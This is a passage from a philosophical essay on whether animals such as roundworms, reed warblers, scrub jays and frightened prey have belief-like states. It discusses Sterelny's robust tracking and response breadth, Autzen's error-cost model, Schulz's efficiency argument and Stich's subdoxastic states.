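Wants can affect what people notice, and Ghosh and colleagues compare the worm's circuit to systems in the human brain that direct attention to food-related cues during hunger. So the effect of hunger on ASH doesn't rule out a belief-like state elsewhere in the worm. Five hours of hunger also increased crossing among worms without the tyramine receptor, so hunger must act through a second route, which might leave the worm's information about the barrier unchanged.

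### How many cues, and what they are cues to

The worm at the ring uses two cues, but this isn't robust tracking, which means following one feature of the surroundings through several cues. The odour is a cue to food and the sugar is a cue to the danger of drying out, so the worm is weighing two features against each other. If it lost its sense of smell, the sugar wouldn't help it find food.

The worms in the experiment were also easy to fool about food. A drop of diacetyl drew most of them across a 2 molar ring, although there was no food on the plate. Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, describe worms that approach a food odour where there is no food, then stop responding to it and explore elsewhere. A real patch of bacteria has a taste and a texture as well as a smell. *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*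 (2018) notes that one environmental stimulus can activate several sensory neurons, whose signals the nervous system must then integrate. The worm may therefore track food more robustly once it reaches some, but the ring experiment didn't test this.

ASH has a better claim to robust tracking, because it responds to several harmful things, including some chemicals, touch and high concentrations of sugar. If the feature it tracks is danger, it has many cues that can substitute for one another, but if the feature is the risk of drying out, it has only one. Almost any general alarm looks like robust tracking if we describe what it tracks broadly enough. The reed warbler's case doesn't depend on such a broad description, since its cues are all signs of a cuckoo's egg. The worm's dangers have little in common except that they harm the worm, so there is less reason to prefer "danger" to a list of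 the things that excite ASH.

### How many behaviours

When ASH is active, the worm tends to back up and change direction, and it may also eat more slowly. *AIM interneurons mediate feeding suppression through the TYRA-2 receptor in C. elegans* (2018) describes a circuit in which bad tastes act through ASH and RIM to suppress feeding, while attractive odours act through AWA to increase it. Backing up and eating more slowly are two effects of one signal, but both are useful whenever something nearby is harmful, and they can happen together. They may therefore count as one response, like the toad's prey-catching sequence.

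Experience can reverse a worm's response to sugar. *Antagonistic regulation of salt and sugar chemotaxis plasticity* (2023) reports that worms normally avoid glucose, at concentrations far below those in the ring, but approach it after feeding in its presence for five hours. Five hours with glucose but no food didn't make it attractive. Fructose also became attractive after worms had fed in its presence. The worm's response to these sugars is therefore more flexible than the cockroach's wind-triggered turn. But learning seems to change only whether the worm moves toward or away from the sugar, without giving it information about sugar that it can use for anything else.

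If RIM and its tyramine served as a general record of threat, removing them should disturb other decisions about threats. *Molecular and cellular modulators for multisensory integration in C. elegans* (2019) tested a different decision, whether to leave a patch of food when a repellent is nearby. Worms that lacked tyramine still left normally, and so did worms with RIM and a neighbouring pair of neurons silenced. The worm could still have a shared record of threat, but it doesn't seem to be in RIM.

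A decision can depend on many inputs even if each input affects nothing else. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* (2020) reports recordings from AVA, a neuron that helps drive the worm backwards. A two-second puff of glycerol, a repellent, near the worm's nose excited AVA for some time, but the effect was much weaker when diacetyl, an attractant, was present. Attraction and repulsion therefore partly cancel in a neuron close to the muscles. Hunger, infection and a dozen other conditions could also affect such a neuron, and its output would still control only whether the worm backed up. Infection does seem to affect some of the worm's decisions. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (2026) reports that bacteria in the gut can cancel the effect of hunger on decisions between threat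 and reward.

Ghosh and colleagues also built a computer model with only five types of neuron: the two sensors, RIM and two motor neurons. They fitted it to the behaviour of fed worms, then imitated hunger by inhibiting RIM. They chose the amount of inhibition to match how many ordinary worms crossed after an hour without food. Although the model had no state with the breadth of a belief, it then reproduced the general pattern for worms without the tyramine receptor and for rings without an odour.

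The worm's longer-lasting states look more promising. A worm on food alternates between dwelling, when it stays in one place to feed, and roaming, when it explores. MIT researchers followed about ten key neurons in moving worms to find the circuit behind the switch (Technology Networks, *Brain Circuit Helps Worms Decide Whether To Feast or Forage*). The circuit can integrate several streams of sensory information (Neuroscience News, *Feast or Forage*). Scheer and Bargmann (2023), in *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that these states affect whether a worm leaves a patch of food. Worms usually start to leave while roaming, with a brief burst of speed, and dwelling suppresses leaving.

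Here several cues influence one state, and that state affects more than one of the worm's behaviours. But roaming and dwelling are ways of behaving, so a state whose function is to sustain one of them isn't decoupled. Scheer and Bargmann describe roaming and dwelling as states of high and low arousal. As with the vervets, arousal can change many behaviours at once without registering any particular feature of the surroundings.

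Hunger has even wider effects. *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2022) lists changes in egg-laying, mating and foraging, and in responses to carbon dioxide, salt and pheromones. But hunger is a motivational state, so the breadth of its effects can't make it belief-like.

Ten neurons are a small part of the worm's nervous system, and a state that guides many behaviors could depend on a pattern of activity across far more of them. Recordings from most of the brain would be good evidence of such a state if they showed the same pattern whenever food was near, whether the worm was feeding, searching or facing a barrier. An experimenter would then need to change the pattern and see whether all three behaviors changed.

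### Where to draw the line

The worm's flexible behaviour supports Christensen's first criticism less than it might seem to. How much support it gives largely depends on what he means by "properly understood". The worm has many decoupled states if the term covers any state that combines with others to affect several behaviours, but these experiments don't show that it has any if such a state must track a particular feature of the world without determining the response to it.

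Showing that the earliest nervous systems had states with many effects would not help much either. *An option space for early neural evolution* (Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) distinguishes two traditional explanations of why nervous systems evolved. Input-output models emphasise the link from sensing to action, while internal coordination models emphasise how the parts of a body, especially its muscles, work together. A state that coordinated muscles could affect the whole body while registering very little about the world outside it.

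Walmsley answers Christensen much as he answers Akins and Pollon. He says Sterelny's account doesn't need major revision, but does need more detail about the continuity between simple and complex control, which he tries to supply. Continuity does protect Sterelny from a simple counterexample, because a worm can have slightly more response breadth than a cockroach without having a decoupled representation. But without a threshold on this continuum, we can't use it to determine whether the worm's states are belief-like.

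One could accept that the roundworm's states are belief-like to a very small degree, without saying that the worm believes there is sugar ahead in the way a person might. But if almost every animal has belief-like states to some degree, robust tracking and response breadth only help to rank animals, and no longer separate those that have such states from those that don't.

A threshold would restore the separation, but it would need a justification. Sterelny used multi-cue tracking to separate representation from mere detection. In a review of his 2001 essays, the philosopher Andrew Sneddon notes that Sterelny had come to see that line as somewhat arbitrary. Sneddon agrees, but thinks the difference between fragile and robust abilities matters even if it isn't the mark of representation. A rule requiring two cues and two responses would be just as arbitrary, and whether ASH passed would depend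 on how coarsely we described danger and how we counted slower feeding.

A better threshold would be the point where an animal has to start working differently. If a response depends on n yes-or-no facts, an animal with a separate link for every combination needs 2ⁿ links, which is 256 for eight facts and 512 for nine. Neurons and links don't correspond one to one, but a worm with 302 neurons could presumably handle fewer facts this way than a monkey could. An animal that recorded the facts separately and combined them as needed wouldn't need a link for every combination.

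However, an animal that only added up reasons to go forward and reasons to go back, as the worm's AVA neurons seem to do in a small way, would also pass the test. It would need only one connection for each fact and no belief-like state. The threshold would also depend on brain size, so a worm could pass with less response breadth than a monkey would need.

The other option is to add a further condition, as Christensen's second criticism suggests. For example, we might require that a change in what the animal wants can alter what it does without altering what it registers. On present evidence, the loop between RIM and ASH would fail that condition no matter how many cues fed into it or how many behaviours it affected.

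## Why natural selection might favour such states

Robust tracking and response breadth can occur separately. The reed warbler, for example, weighs several cues to decide whether to reject an egg, but has few other uses for the result. Sterelny nevertheless expects response breadth to lead to robust tracking, because errors in a state do more harm when an animal uses that state for many purposes.

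His argument starts from the two ways an animal can be wrong about a predator. It can register one that isn't there (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to register one that is (a false negative, or miss). If the state only makes the animal run, a false alarm wastes some energy and feeding time, while a miss may be fatal. Natural selection can therefore favour a nervous animal over a more accurate one, as long as the nervous animal's extra mistakes do little harm.

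Sterelny conjectures that this changes once a state has many uses. Suppose the burrowing animal that registers a hawk also uses that state to decide where to feed later and whether to let its young out. A false alarm that once led only to a short run might now keep it away from the best grass all day. False alarms and missed hawks are each harmful for at least one use, so the animal does best by making fewer of both, for example by using more cues.

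### Counting the cost of mistakes

Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tests this argument with a mathematical model. The model begins with a tightly linked state, one that always leads to the same response. A predator is either present or absent, and the animal runs if and only if it registers one. The payoff, V, depends on whether a predator is present and whether the animal runs.

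| | Animal runs | Animal stays |
|---|---|---|
| Predator present | V₁₁ = 1 | V₁₂ = 0.1 |
| Predator absent | V₂₁ = 0.5 | V₂₂ = 1 |

Let p be the chance that a predator is present. Let m be the false negative rate, which is how often the animal misses a predator that is present, and let f be the false positive rate, which is how often it registers a predator when there is none. The animal's expected fitness, W, is then:

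W = p[(1 − m)V₁₁ + mV₁₂] + (1 − p)[fV₂₁ + (1 − f)V₂₂]

The first half of the formula covers occasions with a predator and the second half covers occasions without one. With the payoffs in the table, it simplifies to W = 1 − 0.9pm − 0.5(1 − p)f, so each miss lowers the payoff by 0.9 and each false alarm lowers it by 0.5.

Autzen compares two mechanisms for detecting predators. Mechanism 1 gives a false alarm on 5% of the occasions without a predator and misses 10% of the predators that are present. Mechanism 2 has a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 5%. In the next table, the results for predators present 50% and 1% of the time are Autzen's. The 40% row and the overall error rates follow from the same assumptions.

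| Chance of a predator | Fitness, mechanism 1 | Fitness, mechanism 2 | Overall errors, mechanism 1 | Overall errors, mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 0.949 | 0.952 | 7% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.974 | 0.950 | about 5% | about 10% |

Mechanism 2 does better than mechanism 1 only when predators are common enough. An animal that changes from mechanism 1 to mechanism 2 lowers its false negative rate by 0.05, which gains it 0.05 × 0.9 × p. It also raises its false positive rate by 0.05, which loses it 0.05 × 0.5 × (1 − p). The change is a net gain when 0.9p is greater than 0.5(1 − p), so p must be greater than 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36.

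Autzen objects that Sterelny considers how harmful each mistake is but not how many chances the animal has to make it. Statisticians call this neglect of background frequencies the base-rate fallacy. If a predator is present one time in a hundred, the animal has 99 chances to give a false alarm for every chance to miss a predator, so false alarms can do more harm in total even though each one does less.

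The criticism seems a little harsh. Sterelny wrote only that selection can favour a mechanism with a higher error rate, as in the 40% row, where mechanism 2 makes more mistakes overall and still does better. His claim would be false only if it meant that selection must always favour the mechanism whose mistakes do less harm.

Base rates also affect how often a detection system's alarms are correct. Artiga has suggested that most of a cockroach's escapes are probably false alarms. Autzen shows that this depends on how common predators are. With mechanism 1's error rates, more than four in five escapes would be false alarms if predators were present 1% of the time, but only about one in twenty if they were present half the time.

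These figures assume that each animal meets predators independently. If the whole population faces the same danger at once, as it might in a thunderstorm, Autzen uses the average logarithm of fitness instead, which gives more weight to very bad outcomes. Base rates still matter under this measure, and with the same payoffs and error rates, the crossover moves only from about 36% to about 35%.

### When the response depends on other things

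To model response breadth, Autzen lets background information affect what the animal does. The model sorts responses into two groups, evasive actions and everything else. The animal takes evasive action with probability q₁ when it registers a predator and q₀ when it registers none. If the link between registering a predator and taking evasive action is tight, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0. If the link is loose, the two values are closer together, because the animal sometimes has a reason not to take evasive action when it registers a predator, or to take it when it registers none.

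If the false negative rate falls by an amount d, expected fitness rises by:

d × p × (V₁₁ − V₁₂) × (q₁ − q₀)

In the model, selection favours an animal that misses fewer predators, provided that registering a predator makes evasive action more likely and the animal's false positive rate stays the same. To that extent, the model supports Sterelny.

However, more accurate tracking brings the largest benefit when the link between state and response is tight. Suppose the animal takes evasive action with probability q₁ = 0.75 when it registers a predator and q₀ = 0.25 when it doesn't. Then q₁ − q₀ is 0.5, and missing fewer predators is worth half as much as it would be with a tight link. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, the state makes no difference to what the animal does, so selection doesn't favour accuracy. A looser link therefore can't by itself explain why tracking should improve.

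Sterelny's claim also depends on what "more reliable" means. Autzen counts one mechanism as more reliable than another only if it is better on one error rate and no worse on the other, which leaves mechanisms 1 and 2 unranked. Other definitions can give odd results. If we ranked mechanisms by their miss rate first, one that missed 5% of predators and gave false alarms half the time would count as more reliable than one that missed 6% and gave false alarms 5% of the time. On Autzen's figures, selection would favour the second mechanism, which would have a fitness of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the first.

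The weaker pressure with a loose link partly reflects a simplification in the model. Background information affects what the animal does but not which response is best. Evasive action is always the better response when a predator is near, so an animal that keeps feeding because of something else it knows always does worse. In real cases of response breadth, the background often changes which response is best. Running is a bad idea, for example, if the burrow is too far away to reach. An animal that uses this information well need not benefit any less from knowing about the hawk.

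The model also includes only one decision, whereas Sterelny's argument is about states that contribute to many. We can easily extend it to an animal that uses the same state for several decisions by adding up the harm a miss does in each, and doing the same for false alarms. Each new use adds to the totals, so three decisions that each create half the usual pressure for accuracy together create one and a half times as much. This supports Sterelny's idea that a state with many uses needs to be more accurate, though the reason is the number of uses and not the looseness of each link.

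It doesn't support his further suggestion that selection stops favouring one kind of error over the other. Suppose the state has a second use in which a miss lowers fitness by 0.5 and a false alarm lowers it by 0.9. Each kind of error then lowers fitness by a total of 1.4 over the two uses. But if predators are present less than half the time, mechanism 1 is still better, because the animal has more chances to give false alarms than to miss predators. The two kinds of error would matter equally only if the fitness losses and the base rates balanced.

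A decoupled state gives an animal another way to deal with mistakes that differ in how harmful they are. The animal can estimate the chance of a hawk as accurately as possible and be cautious when acting on that estimate. For example, it might run if the chance is above 10%, but give up its feeding ground only above 60%. A detection system can't do this, because it has no estimate apart from the response.

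*The subtleties of error management* examines the same issue in people, namely whether biases that protect against serious errors are biases in thinking or only in behaviour. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, used a model and an experiment to study how people who learn from one another are affected when some errors are more serious than others. This imbalance led to fewer serious errors and more of the less serious ones. But in the model, beliefs often still evolved in the correct direction unless people had a strong cognitive bias. Choices can therefore be cautious without beliefs becoming badly distorted, at least in people.

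The two properties might also occur together because accurate tracking makes new uses of the state worthwhile. In mechanism 1, with predators present 1% of the time, selection favours a new response to the state only if its benefit when a predator is present is more than 5.5 times its harm when there is none. If extra cues reduced the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, the benefit would only have to be a little over half the harm. Robust tracking would then come first and response breadth would follow. The reed warbler, with its good tracking and few responses, fits this order better than Sterelny's, though one species is very little evidence.

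### Saving on separate rules

Armin Schulz doubts that flexibility is the main benefit of belief-like states. In *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010), he argues that an animal driven entirely by reflexes can be just as flexible as one with beliefs and desires. He thinks beliefs and desires evolved because they let an animal do the same things more efficiently, a view he developed in his book *Efficient Cognition* (2018).

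Suppose an animal can register ten situations and has five needs, and that what it should do depends on both. If it has a separate rule for every pair, it needs 10 × 5 = 50 rules, such as drinking when it is thirsty and at the stream. It could live well with these rules, but if the stream dried up, it might have to change five of them, one for each need. If it instead had a record of what each situation offered, and a general rule for finding whatever it currently needed, it would have to change only the record for the stream.

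This saving depends on a pattern in what the animal should do. If the fifty best responses had nothing in common, no general rule could produce them, and the animal would need all fifty rules.

In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, a blog post about his book, Schulz describes two ways such states can make decision making more efficient. A belief-like state can "chunk" together many perceptions that call for the same behaviour. A desire-like state lets the animal work out a response instead of looking it up in a table. In a review of the book, Drayson (2018) illustrates chunking with an animal that can detect a predator by sight, smell or sound, and takes cover each time. The animal could have three separate reflexes, or it could group the three cues into one representation of the predator and have one rule for taking cover.

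However, the grouping also requires the animal to have a link from each cue to the shared state. If there are c cues and r responses suited to different circumstances, separate rules require c × r links, while a shared state requires c + r.

| Cues | Responses | Links with separate rules | Links with a shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 8 |

A shared state reduces the number of links only if it connects several cues to several responses. The animal that always takes cover has only one response, so it saves no links by grouping its cues. This is a more direct reason than Sterelny's to expect robust tracking and response breadth to occur together.

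The count is also relevant to the grain objection. A shared state and a collection of fixed links can produce the same behaviour, but an animal has to grow and maintain its links, so the two designs may require different amounts of resources. Selection could therefore favour one over the other even though an observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

Schulz accepts that representation is usually slower than reflex and takes more attention. He expects natural selection to favour it when the right response depends on many perceptions, the animal can work out that response fairly easily, and the environment changes often. His example is a great ape deciding whether to join a coalition. The invitation could be a hand gesture or an eye movement, from five high-ranking apes or seven lower-ranking ones, but the decision may depend mostly on the size of the coalition and the ranks of its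 members. The cockroach, by contrast, has only a fraction of a second to escape, and it can get most of the information it needs from a gust of wind.

The philosopher Shannon Spaulding, commenting on the post, asked whether some decisions are possible only for an animal that can represent its options. Schulz agreed that some would be hard to make by reflex, but thought that an animal driven by reflexes could mimic them if it learned quickly enough. The scrub jays are a difficult case for this reply because they applied what they had learned about spoiled crickets to a tray they had not yet revisited. A bird with only reflexes would have needed a rule in advance for every combination of food, place and rate of spoilage. That may be possible in principle, but with so many rules there is little practical difference between making the decision inefficiently and being unable to make it.

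Drayson's main objection is that Schulz compares the resources used by reflexes and representations without a common measure. A cockroach turns away from the wind without considering its other reflexes, but Schulz writes as if a reflex-driven animal had to store and consider its dispositions. In one of his examples, representation cuts their number from 16 to 8. Reflexes take energy to build and maintain, whereas representations also take time and effort to use. Counting links doesn't provide a common measure, because it assumes that every link uses the same amount of resources and leaves out the work of combining information when the animal makes a decision.

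Drayson also doubts that fewer connections always make a brain more efficient. Pruning connections helps only if the energy saved outweighs any loss in performance. Sometimes an animal's body makes an internal representation unnecessary. The arrangement of a female cricket's ears, for example, lets her find a chirping male without internally representing where he is.

An animal might also learn the values of its actions without learning much about the world. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, gives the example of model-free reinforcement learning, a method from computer science. The learner has a value for each action in each state it can distinguish. After acting, it adjusts that value by comparing the reward it received with the reward it expected. It has no separate record of how one state leads to another, but it can come close to the best solution to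 some problems. Spurrett argues that simple preferences could therefore have evolved before belief-like states. He cautions that these programs often start with problems of perception already solved. A program that learns chess, for instance, usually doesn't have to recognise the pieces by sight.

With the ten situations and five needs, this kind of learner would have values for its actions in each of the fifty combinations. If the stream dried up, the learner would have to discover the change separately for each need. This problem would be more serious the more often streams dried up, which fits Schulz's view that frequent change favours representation.

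### What an evolutionary explanation can settle

Sterelny and Schulz disagree about the benefit of belief-like states, but they could be describing the same states. Suppose an animal registers hawks through several cues and uses the result in many different actions. Whether this arrangement spread because it prevented mistakes or because it needed fewer connections, the animal would register hawks and respond to them in the same way. If belief depends on a state's role, the state would be equally belief-like under either explanation.

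In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) separates the question of what capacity he means by preferences from the question of when it would benefit an organism. *The benefits of rule following* similarly asks when and why we should expect organisms to have desires rather than simpler drives. Autzen's model shows why it is sensible to separate these questions. The model treats a tightly linked state the same whether one cue or many produce it, so we can't infer from a calculation of the state's fitness whether it tracks anything robustly, let alone whether it is a belief.

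Sterelny defines decoupling in terms of function, so evolution matters more if a state's function depends on its history, as Millikan holds. Suppose a state spread through a population only because it made animals run from hawks, and a few of them have recently begun to use it for other things as well. On a historical view, its function may still be to make them run, in which case it isn't decoupled. To decide this, we would need to know the history of that particular state, and a general argument that flexible states are useful wouldn't be enough.

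The usefulness of an ability doesn't show that an animal has it. Reed warblers would benefit greatly from recognising cuckoo chicks, but they don't reject them. Spurrett makes his argument conditional on a capacity's drawbacks and on which designs are available to selection, and the same conditions apply to belief-like states.

The evolutionary arguments are more useful for deciding which animals to study. If Schulz is right, belief-like states should be more common in animals whose surroundings change often than in close relatives whose surroundings are stable. If Sterelny is right, they should be more common where other organisms deceive or hide. To test either prediction, researchers would need a way to identify belief-like states without assuming the answer. This is difficult because, as Sterelny remarked in 1992, no particular kind of behaviour is the mark of a general cognitive mechanism.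 An experimenter would have to give both species the same kind of test, such as teaching them a new fact in one place and seeing whether they use it in another.

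## Whether the two properties are enough for belief

A state might have both of Sterelny's properties and still not be a belief. If an animal could learn a fact through several cues, its state would track that fact robustly, and if the animal learned the fact in one place and used it in another, the state would also have some response breadth. The table compares the animals on these two properties and on some other features that might matter.

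| What the animal registers | Cues | Responses | Do the responses share a state? | Do wants change the state's effect? | Does the animal recombine information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockroach: a predator's strike | Wind, with touch acting through a separate pathway | Turning and running | Only one known response to wind | No evidence | No evidence |
| Reed warbler: a cuckoo's egg | The egg's look and timing, cuckoo sightings, neighbours' alarms | Throwing out the egg or deserting it, and perhaps mobbing | Unknown for rejecting and mobbing | No evidence | It combines cues, but for one decision |
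| Frog: prey, threats and barriers | Sight | Snapping, fleeing, going round | Not for prey and barriers, unclear for prey and threats | No evidence | Slightly, when it goes round a barrier to reach a worm |
| Vervet monkey: an eagle | Sight of the eagle, other monkeys' calls | Hiding, leaving a tree, watching | Untested | It wants safety each time | Perhaps, with its own location |
| Rat: what a lever produces | Its own experience of pressing and eating | Pressing the lever or pulling a chain | Perhaps for the sight of the chamber, probably not for causal knowledge | Yes, until pressing becomes a habit | Yes, when the food gains or loses value |
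| Honeybee: a place | Its own flights, other bees' dances | Flying there, flying home, dancing | Probably | Little tested | Yes, one location with another |
| Scrub jay: hidden food | Its memory of hiding the food | Searching there, searching elsewhere, moving the food | Probably | Yes, for food in front of it | Yes, a location with later news about spoilage |
| Roundworm: a sugar barrier | One, unless the feature is danger in general | Backing up, eating more slowly | Yes, but they may be one response | Hunger does, apparently by weakening what the worm registers | It only weighs the barrier against an odour |

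The entry on the jay's wants comes from Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), a press release about Starzak and Newen's work. Hungry jays tend to eat the food in front of them, and jays that aren't hungry hide the leftovers.

The reed warbler uses the widest range of cues. The scrub jay does far better in the last two columns, although in these experiments it knows where its caches are only because it made them. If a belief had to track its subject through several cues, the jay's memory of a cache would not count as a belief, however flexibly the jay used it.

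### Beliefs with one source or no effects

Many human beliefs have a single source too. Someone who asks a stranger when the last bus leaves may believe the answer on that evidence alone. If the stranger is wrong, no second cue will correct the mistake. Yet this person could have reached the same belief by reading a timetable or seeing the bus drive off. Robust tracking may therefore be a property of the system that produces beliefs, even when a particular belief has only one source.

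Stich (1978) points out in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that such a system can have very many sources, because a person with suitable other beliefs can infer almost any belief from almost any other. For example, someone who thinks that the last bus waits for the end of the film can use a cinema programme to work out when the bus leaves. The reed warbler's list of cues is short by comparison, and nobody has shown that a warbler can extend it by inference.

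Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, also looks to the wider system, but he does so to explain what turns a mere detector, a state that correlates with some feature of the world, into a mental representation. On his account, the detector must work within an architecture that explains intelligent behaviour. It must help to guide behaviour towards the thing it detects, and it must owe this role partly to distinctively cognitive processes, such as learning from error. A unit that responds to a single cue could therefore qualify because of the system around it. Rupert's account concerns mental representation in cognitive science, not belief, so it doesn't show that such a unit would be belief-like. It does show how a state can owe its status to a system without itself having every feature of that system.

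The system has to be whatever part of the animal can set up and use the state in question. If it were the whole animal, a person's blink would count as robust tracking just because the person's beliefs track robustly. The honeybee's dances and flights seem to share a system of this kind, while the cockroach's pathways for wind and touch do not.

An animal could also use information flexibly but get it from only one kind of cue. It might detect water by sound alone, then use what it heard to decide where to drink, hunt and cross. Sterelny doubts that such a state would evolve, but that doesn't make several cues necessary for belief.

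Response breadth needs similar treatment, since some beliefs never affect what anyone does. Stich gives the example of a woman who is asked for her mother's maiden name while thinking of other things. The question brings to mind something she has believed all along, but if nobody had asked, she might never have acted on it. He also considers someone who is temporarily paralysed and can't say or do anything. If we ask this person about something he believes, he will generally still be aware that it is so.

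Response breadth must therefore be a capacity to affect behaviour when the occasion arises. This makes it hard to rule out in an animal, because a jay, for example, might remember something that an experimenter never gives it a reason to use.

The blog post *Decoupled Representation* argues that response breadth and decoupling can each occur without the other. An animal might have a broad range of responses but choose among them by reacting to whatever stimuli are present. Another might use a decoupled memory to choose between only two options.

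The first example is unconvincing if each option has its own trigger, because no single state then has breadth. It works only if "decoupled" means independent of the present stimulus, which isn't Sterelny's sense. The second example is better. A juror may use everything she remembers about a trial to choose between two verdicts. Sterelny could answer that her memories might also affect what she tells her family, so they have breadth beyond the verdict. But imagine an animal that is fixed to a rock and can only open or close its shell. It might remember the tides, last week's storm and which shadows had proved harmless, and each memory might lead it to open on one occasion and close on another. Its body would limit how many things it could do, but not how its memories combined. The number of behaviours is then the wrong measure of decoupling, and a better one is how much else can change a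 state's effect.

Starzak and Newen consider a related objection about birds that store food, whose memories might be decoupled but drive only one type of behaviour. They reply that the birds do have some flexibility, and that flexibility would still be a useful test for belief if it were sufficient but not necessary.

### A frightened animal

Fear is a good test of whether the two properties are enough for belief. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) describes emotions as central states of the nervous system that many stimuli can cause ("fan in") and that have many effects ("fan out"). It leaves aside whether the animal consciously feels anything. Such a state can also vary in intensity, outlast its cause and influence the animal in a new situation.

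Even insects may have states of this kind. Fruit flies move about more for some time after repeated puffs of air, and dopamine controls how long this lasts. After vigorous shaking, honeybees become more pessimistic about an ambiguous odour unrelated to the shaking. According to Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* (2018), a dark shadow overhead induces a fear-like state in flies that varies in strength, persists and carries over to other situations.

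Suppose a shadow, a rustle or the smell of a fox can each frighten the burrowing animal. Once frightened, it may run, freeze, stop feeding or keep its young inside. Its fear seems to have robust tracking and response breadth. But fear alone doesn't amount to a belief that there is a hawk overhead or a fox upwind, and the fear may continue long after the animal has seen the danger leave.

Sterelny could object that fear follows no single feature of the world. The objection is fair if loud noises and sudden cold cause the same state, since they may share only the fact that the animal dislikes them. It is less persuasive if the causes are all signs of a predator.

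He could also object that the effects of fear aren't separate responses. Anderson and Adolphs describe many of them as parallel, with heart rate, stress hormones and attention all changing together. Effects that occur together don't show response breadth, for the same reason that the toad's turning and snapping don't. Freezing and fleeing are alternatives, but prey often switch from one to the other as a predator gets closer. An octopus relies on camouflage while a threat is distant, and squirts ink and shoots away when it is near. If closeness just makes fear more intense, then these animals are responding differently to different amounts of fear, rather than combining one state with other information.

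The counterexample still works if fear of the same strength makes an animal flee when there is a way out and freeze when there isn't. Its fear would have real response breadth. Sterelny's best reply would be that fear has the function of producing defensive behaviour, so it isn't decoupled however many forms the defence takes. But this reply relies on the part of his definition that concerns function, and it is hard to combine with his claim that decoupling is just a great deal of response breadth.

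Under Papineau's amendment, a belief-like state must lead to different responses when the animal has different wants. This excludes fear only with the help of his other definitions. A frightened animal might run if it wanted only to save itself, but stay if it also wanted to protect its young, so its fear would pass the test. But fear's function is presumably to get the animal to safety, which makes it a motivational state by Papineau's definition. It is therefore one of the wants that beliefs serve, not a belief-like state.

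General arousal is harder for Papineau to exclude. Anderson and Adolphs note that it is unclear whether arousal is generic or specific to particular kinds of behaviour. If it is generic, it may have no outcome of its own. It might make a hungry animal eat faster and a frightened one run faster, so the same state would have different effects under different wants. Papineau would then have to rely on his requirement that a belief-like state carry information about the animal's circumstances. Arousal carries very little beyond the fact that something has happened.

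### Information cut off from inference

Other states carry a lot of information and help to cause beliefs, but aren't beliefs themselves. Stich calls them subdoxastic states. For example, English speakers can usually tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, but most can't say how. Stich supposes that they store information about the grammar of their language, and that this information leads to a belief about the sentence.

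His example from vision comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed people two copies of a 100-by-100 grid of random black and white dots, one to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have registered the shift, but people couldn't say why they saw depth.

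Stich thinks two features separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs and can report them. Beliefs are also "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Suppose a linguist believes that Chomsky is badly mistaken if English has a certain rule. If she also believes that English has the rule, she is likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If her language system merely stores the rule, as any English speaker's might, she can't draw this conclusion, even though the same information is in her head.

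Many subdoxastic states have neither of Sterelny's properties. The state that registers the shift in the dots depends on one kind of cue and affects little besides judgements about depth. But distance perception as a whole uses many cues, including perspective, texture and nearer objects hiding those behind them. Because some of these cues are redundant, people can still judge depth with one eye closed. If the cues feed a common visual state that guides reaching, ducking and walking, that state tracks distance robustly and has considerable response breadth.

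A state with both of Sterelny's properties may still be cut off from what the person knows. Someone can be certain that the dots in Julesz's stereograms lie on flat sheets and still see some of them in front of others. Her belief that the sheets are flat determines what she says about them, but it doesn't change how they look. Her visual state has both properties, yet it doesn't change in response to evidence that would settle what she believes. I think this is a clearer counterexample than fear, because the state has definite content about the world and isn't motivational.

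The philosopher Gilbert Harman would have rejected the distinction. He argued that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina onward, and that whatever a person uses as a premise in inference is arguably a belief. Stich accepts that such inference probably occurs, but concludes that states other than beliefs can take part in it. The disagreement is partly about words, but if we followed Harman and called the retinal states beliefs, we would still need a new name for the states that combine freely with each other.

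Only the second of Stich's features is much use for animals, since they can't report what they believe. Even a person could have one feature without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, describes someone who is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who isn't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. One might say that this person believes the principle but reasons badly. With an animal that had the same limitation, an observer would have no such judgment to go on, because the evidence for a belief would have to come from what the belief combined with.

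Inferential isolation also comes in degrees, as the last column of the table suggests for the frog, the rat and the jay. None of these animals can combine information in inference nearly as freely as the linguist, who can connect a rule of grammar with any of her beliefs about Chomsky.

### What else belief might require

Starzak and Newen try to describe a minimal kind of belief that some animals could have. Ruhr-Universität Bochum summarises their proposal as four criteria. The animal must have information about the world and be able to use the same information differently under different motivations. It must also be able to process parts of that information separately and recombine them in new ways. The paper groups its conditions differently and includes one missing from this list, that the animal can adjust its information in response to new evidence.

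The requirement of flexible use excludes some animals that learn. When a predator approaches on foot, a piping plover with a nest nearby pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. Plovers can learn that a particular person who has come near the nest without attacking it is harmless. But once a plover in this situation classes something as a predator, its only response is the broken-wing display. Learning changes what triggers the display but gives the bird no new way to use what it knows.

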